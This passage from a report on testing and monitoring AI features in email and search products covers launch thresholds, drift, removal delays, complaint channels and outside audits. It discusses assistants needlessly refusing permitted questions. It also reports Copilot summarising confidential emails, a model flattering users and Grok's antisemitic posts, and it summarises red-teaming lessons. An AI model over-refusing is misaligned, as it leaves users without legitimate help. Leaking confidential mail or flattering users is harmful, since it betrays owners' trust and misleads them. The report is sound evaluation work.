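*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) estimates the number of failures by multiplying the failure rate by the expected number of queries. If customers ask the assistant a million questions a day that involve confidential messages, a 0.1% failure rate would mean 1,000 leaks a day. A test with no leaks in 3,000 trials doesn't rule out that rate.

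The email company might set thresholds like these:

| If the commitment fails | Condition for launch |
|---|---|
| Severe harm that nobody can undo, such as revealing a hidden home address | No confirmed failures, plus a control outside the model that blocks the content |
| Serious harm, such as leaking a confidential email | No unexplained failures, and none in 3,000 new trials after the last fix |
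| Minor harm, such as showing an advert in the wrong place | The upper end of the confidence interval is no more than 0.5 points worse than the old surface |

The last condition uses the upper end of the interval so that a small, imprecise test can't pass just because it found nothing significant.

For the label rule, even the second condition seems too weak, given 1,000 possible leaks a day. The company would do better to filter out confidential messages before they reach the model. Engineers could then test the filter with every combination of folder, label and account type. That might take a few hundred checks, and the results wouldn't depend on how the model words its answers. They would still need to run the full test of the assistant, in case some messages reach the model by another route.

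The thresholds also need a limit on unnecessary refusals. If the assistant refuses to discuss 8% of the unlabelled twins, the company has protected confidential mail partly by making the product worse. Steel and colleagues argue that competition corrects excessive caution because users leave a product that refuses too much, whereas a company rarely loses a customer when its chatbot harms someone. That is a good reason to put safety failures first, but competition can't correct every unnecessary refusal. An employee usually can't choose a different email program, and refusals that mainly affect a small group, such as speakers of one language, may barely reduce sales.

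If a manager decides to launch despite a failed test, the company should record who decided, when and why, so that nobody can later mistake the choice for an oversight.

### What companies have published

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who are part of that team, recommend attacking complete systems as well as models, because the weak point may be a filter or database around the model. The team also imitates ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have to fix them.

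"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" distinguishes red teaming from safety benchmarks, which measure harms that are already defined. An inventory of existing commitments is closer to a benchmark, since the company knows each promise in advance. The company also needs red teaming, because the list doesn't show every way a new feature could break a promise. None of the paper's eight main lessons is about comparing a new feature with the older product it joins.

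There is little public evidence that any company systematically tests its inherited commitments. Google hasn't published the side-by-side comparisons it ran before launching AI Overviews. Microsoft's documented exceptions for sensitivity labels suggest that it has examined that one commitment in detail. Meta's automated reviews produce lists of safeguards that resemble an inventory of commitments, but Meta hasn't released them.

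No company appears to have published a full inventory with failure rates for both the old and new surfaces, though some may have one internally. Laws that require large platforms to assess risks before launch give them a reason to do this work, but don't specifically require a paired test.

### Vague and unwritten commitments

A test can't settle what a vague policy means. When two of the models in Majumdar and colleagues' study reached the same decision about a post, they tended to cite the same rules, but when they disagreed they often cited different ones. One model would label a post rude because it fit the definition, while the other labeled it safe because of an exception. More test cases would only produce more such disagreements. The policy owner has to decide which reading is right, and if that changes the reading, testers have to judge the old surface again by the same standard.

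Unwritten duties are harder to deal with. No policy guaranteed that a badly protected salary list would be hard to find, and Reddit's moderators may never have needed a written right to delete text that Reddit had added to their pages. An inventory based on documents and code would probably miss both. Moderators, administrators and support staff know which informal protections they rely on, so the company should ask them before launch.

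Testers can also read a random sample of paired outputs without any rule in mind and note anything the new surface reveals that the old one didn't. In the email test, they might notice that the assistant never quotes a confidential message but tells users how many of them the legal department sent last week. The label rule, as written, allows that, so somebody would have to decide whether it should.

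## Checks after launch: removal delays, drift and outside audits

A launch test shows how the product behaved on the day the company ran it. The email company's assistant could pass the test in March and leak a draft in June because engineers have since installed a newer model, reworded the system prompt, rebuilt the index or loosened a filter. Testers use the term "drift" for changes in behaviour after launch.

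Drift can happen within a day. On 10 July 2025, Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. When asked the same question a day later, it named falling birth rates. Çetin and colleagues attribute the change to system prompts that xAI had quietly introduced, rather than to chance or new training data.

After launch, a company can measure how long removals take, repeat its launch tests, accept complaints about generated answers, and keep a way to turn the feature off.

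### Timing a removal

To measure removal delay, a search company can publish test pages that each contain a harmless invented fact, such as the name of a village's prize-winning vegetable. Once both the ordinary results and the AI answers use a page, the company removes it. It then searches for the fact and asks the AI about it every hour, and records how long after the removal each one keeps using the page. The email company can do the same by labelling a message "Confidential" after the assistant has started quoting it.

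A tester has to ask the same question several times to check that a fact has been removed, because the answers can vary. If the fact appeared in half of the answers before the removal, five answers in a row would omit it by chance about 3% of the time, even if the removal had failed. If it appeared in only a fifth of them, the tester would need 14 such answers in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

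Suppose the company removes 11 pages, and all of them leave the ordinary results within six hours. The AI answers stop using ten of them after 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14, 16, 20, 26 and 70 hours. The last page still appears when the test ends after 30 days. The median delay is 14 hours, but the company should also report the two slowest cases, 70 hours and "more than 30 days", because the median doesn't show how long they took. It can't calculate a mean, because the last page hadn't disappeared by the end of the test, and leaving that page out would hide the worst failure.

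Eleven pages are too few to find a rare fault reliably. If one removal in 20 gets stuck, a test of this size has a 57% chance of missing the problem. With 59 pages, the chance falls to just under 5%. Tests with new pages also measure only the delay in retrieval, because the model hasn't seen those pages in training. The model might still repeat a claim from a page that had been online for years before it was removed.

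Google estimates that a website's content will disappear from AI features within one to two days after the site opts out, though some may take longer because of caching and propagation, according to its *Search generative AI control*. The setting took effect on 17 June 2026, at first only for British sites, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Deep Dive On Google Search Generative AI Controls* (2026). It became available worldwide on 31 August. The estimate covers publishers' opt-outs, so it may not apply to removals due to court orders or spam penalties.

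Website owners can now measure some removal delays themselves. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced figures on how often a site appears in AI Overviews and AI Mode. Search Engine Journal reports that owners can break the figures down by page, country and date, so an owner who removes a page could watch its count fall to zero. The figures come from real searches, including ones a tester wouldn't think to try. But sites that rarely appear in AI answers may get no report, and someone whose address is on another person's website can't see that site's figures.

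Ordinary search can also apply a removal unevenly. In *Bing webmaster tools cant create support ticket*, swany971 (2026) asked why Bing's removal tool had rejected a request. A moderator on Microsoft's forum replied that the tool checks Bing's stored copy of the page, not the snippet in the search results. The snippet can therefore still show the offending words after they have gone from the stored copy, and the tool will reject a request to remove them. A removal test should check every place where the text can appear.

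### Repeating the launch tests

The company should rerun its launch tests whenever it changes the model, prompt, filters or index. Models can change often. Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google began rolling out Gemini 3 Flash in AI Mode in December 2025 and began giving Pro subscribers Gemini 4 Carbon in November 2026. The company also needs to run the tests on a fixed schedule, such as once a week, because a supplier may update a model without notice and engineers may not realise that a change matters.

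Microsoft (2026) says in its transparency note for the consumer version of Copilot that it updates its evaluations each time it changes the product or revises a safeguard. Human labellers score each new evaluation first, and Microsoft then automates it by having a language model do the scoring. The note gives no results, so readers can't tell whether Copilot has improved or got worse.

Repeated tests need an alarm threshold, since some results will vary by chance. Suppose the email company tests the assistant on 500 unlabelled messages every week, and at launch the assistant wrongly refused 2% of them, or about ten. If the alarm goes off at 17 refusals, chance alone will trigger it slightly more than once a year. At 20, false alarms will come only about once every six years, but if the refusal rate doubles, the alarm will have only about an even chance of going off in any given week. A single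 leaked confidential message should set off the alarm.

The alarm should respond to falls as well as rises. Copilot's refusals of election questions dropped sharply in 2024, and outside researchers observed the change three months after their first test. With an internal alarm, somebody at Microsoft would at least have had to record whether the company intended the change.

Some questions should stay the same from week to week so that the results are comparable, and others should be new.

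### Complaints about an answer that may not recur

Complaint forms for search results usually ask for a web address. A generated answer may not have one, and an employee investigating the complaint may see different text from what the user saw. A suitable form would save the question, the answer, its sources and the time.

YouTube has a separate form for legal complaints about its AI features, including its conversational tool, automatically generated quizzes, search overviews and video summaries. Google accepts complaints there about content that is unlawful in the user's country, but the form doesn't cover answers that are dangerous but legal, such as bad advice about a medicine.

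In Google Search, a user can click the thumbs-down icon under an AI Overview, choose "Report a problem" and select a category. The report includes the user's latest query and its results, according to Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*. This records an answer that may later change, but only if the user still has it on their screen. The German doctor accused of a crime in an AI Mode answer heard about it from a colleague, so he would have had to reproduce the accusation before he could report it this way. Google describes these reports as feedback for improving the feature and doesn't promise a reply.

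Google has another form for people whose likeness someone has generated or altered with the Gemini app, but asking for the picture's removal requires a different form.

Microsoft's reporting process for Bing is still mostly designed for links. *How to report a concern or contact Bing* invites reports about web addresses or other information in the results, and directs people who find factual errors to a feedback link. It recommends that people who want content removed contact the website that published it. This advice is sensible for an ordinary result but useless if Bing's AI wrote the sentence. Users of the consumer Copilot can send feedback, which Microsoft's operations teams review.

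Meta offers a form for reporting a source or link that Meta AI used in an answer, and users can also mark an answer as a "bad response". The form could help with a link to a scam, but a teenager who receives a sexual message from a chatbot may have no link to report. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineer, doubts that such a teenager would know which reporting category to choose, according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*. He suggests a button that lets Meta count children's bad experiences even if they don't file a full report.

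Mistral's *How can I report harmful or illegal content?* describes a broader process, in which the French AI company accepts reports of content that is illegal, harmful or against its rules, and can examine both the user's input and the model's output. A reviewer needs both because an innocent question and a deliberate attempt to elicit prohibited content can produce the same output.

After a complaint, the company should ask the question many times and in different words, then add the case to its weekly tests.

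### Turning a feature off

A company can also keep a switch that turns an AI feature off for a topic, a country or a group of users until it finds the cause of a fault. Meta's block on AI characters for teenagers is an example of a switch for a user group. Google already hides some AI Overviews after generating them. Hu and colleagues found that some of the affected pages had a banner saying no AI Overview was available, while others gave no sign that Google had withheld one.

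Google doesn't let users turn AI Overviews off, but they can select a "Web" filter after each search to see only links.

An off switch for one AI feature can leave the same answer available through another. When Google withdrew its summaries about liver tests, AI Mode remained available for the same questions, according to Dataconomy. A company should test the switch on every surface before needing it, and measure how long it takes to work. Someone outside the team that launched the feature should be able to use the switch, because that team has the most to lose from turning the feature off.

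The main drawback of switching off an AI feature is that it removes good answers along with bad ones. Switching it off for a whole country blocks more harmless questions than switching it off for one topic, and the fault remains in other countries. Switching it off for teenagers requires a reliable way to identify which users are teenagers.

In search, though, users may gain something when the summaries disappear. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) found less variety in AI Overviews than in traditional results in every category it examined. The difference remained after the researchers paraphrased both to remove differences in writing style. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) found that people clicked a source cited in an AI Overview in only about 1% of visits. They also clicked less overall on pages with AI Overviews, although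 that could partly reflect the kinds of questions that trigger them.

### What researchers can measure from outside

Researchers can run many of these checks without a company's help. AI Forensics' *Algorithmic Auditing of LLM-based search engines* (2024) describes a system for testing Copilot. The researchers wrote 119 question templates, most with a blank for a detail such as a party or country. Software filled in the blanks and translated the questions, producing 11,164 prompts in five languages. An automated browser submitted them through internet addresses in different countries and saved the answers and sources for people to label. The system can repeat the questions on a schedule, so it can detect drift as well as errors.

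The results depend on whose searches the researchers study. Hu and colleagues searched without logging in to keep personal history from affecting the answers. This makes the results easier to compare, but logged-in users may see something else. Chapekis and colleagues, at the Pew Research Center, studied the browsing data of a panel of volunteers. This data shows what happened in real searches, but researchers can't make a panel ask the rare questions most likely to expose a fault.

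Answers also vary when nothing about the user changes. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of Reddit's generative search, found that identical questions often retrieved substantially different sources even when the answers were worded similarly. Results were much less consistent for small communities than for large ones, so an audit that tested only large ones would make the system look more stable than it is. The researchers recommend repeating each question and including the variation in the reported uncertainty.

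Repeated answers to the same query also aren't independent evidence. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026), which tracked how long AI Overviews kept citing the same sources, therefore treats all the answers to a query as one group when it calculates uncertainty.

Outside testing may also become harder. Search Engine Roundtable reported that in November 2026 Google was testing whether to make users sign in after their first search, to block automated collection. That could protect Google from abusive scraping, but it would also obstruct audits run without an account.

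Outsiders have little access to office assistants. They can create test files in their own accounts, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros did with "Project Bunny", but they can't see whether the same label fails at a hospital with different settings.

### What the Digital Services Act adds

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to request data from very large platforms and search engines, one for public data and one for data that only the company holds. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) summarises a September talk by Katrin Weller, of the German research institute GESIS, on how this works in practice.

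Researchers could use a company's private data to learn what no outside test can show, such as how often an election filter blocked answers in each language or when the company changed its prompt. They have also asked for the results of A/B tests, in which a company gives a new feature to some users and not others. Such a test of an AI summary could supply the baseline that outside researchers lack.

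As of 16 September 2026, regulators hadn't approved any requests for private data. Applicants have to work at an academic institution, study a systemic risk and show that the data isn't publicly available elsewhere. They must apply separately for each platform, and the Irish regulator makes the final decision in most cases. They also have to guess what data exists, because companies' published catalogues are superficial. Guessing is especially difficult with search engines, because researchers understand their internal data less well than that of social networks.

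Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026, and Reddit to its list of very large platforms (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Researchers should therefore be able to request data on Reddit Answers too.

Researchers can also read the risk assessments and audits that companies publish under the Act. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, caution that these documents measure companies against the Act's list of risks and don't establish whether users are safe. In its 2026 report, X acknowledges that AI features can make fake intimate images cheaper to produce, but mostly treats them as pictures made elsewhere. TikTok reports labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year but doesn't make clear what share of all AI-generated videos it labelled.

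Auditors sometimes reject a company's reasoning. Pornhub argued against checking every visitor's age, saying this would push people to less safe sites, but its auditor, FTI Consulting, rated it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running.

### What companies disclose after a fault

AI companies sometimes explain faults in their models publicly. After Grok posted antisemitic messages, xAI published the cause, the duration (16 hours) and the fix. According to Çetin and colleagues, OpenAI disclosed in GPT-5's system card, a public safety document, that it had adjusted an earlier model's system prompt after release because the model flattered users too much. These companies chose what to disclose, and Musk's explanation of Grok's posts differed from xAI's.

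Google disclosed less when it withdrew health summaries in January 2026. Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026) reports that Google told the Guardian it doesn't comment on individual removals within Search, so people who had already relied on a withdrawn summary received no correction. In September, Google did reply publicly to a complaint about a race-based AI Overview and blamed the source website. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Blames Website For Race Based AI Overview Response* describes such replies as rare.

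Microsoft's advisory to customers about the fault that let Copilot summarise confidential emails had a tracking number and identified the cause and the two affected folders. But Microsoft didn't say how many customers the fault had affected, and in 2025 it had decided not to tell customers about the gaps in Copilot's audit log at all.

These few cases suggest that disclosure depends partly on who was affected. A business that pays for office software may receive an advisory, while a person who reads a wrong search answer has no similar channel. The cases don't prove that AI companies are generally more open, and xAI also owned the social network where its chatbot failed.

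Even a detailed notice is of limited use without a reliable start date for the fault. A law firm that knows only when Microsoft fixed the fault can't tell which of its earlier Copilot summaries might contain a client's confidential emails.
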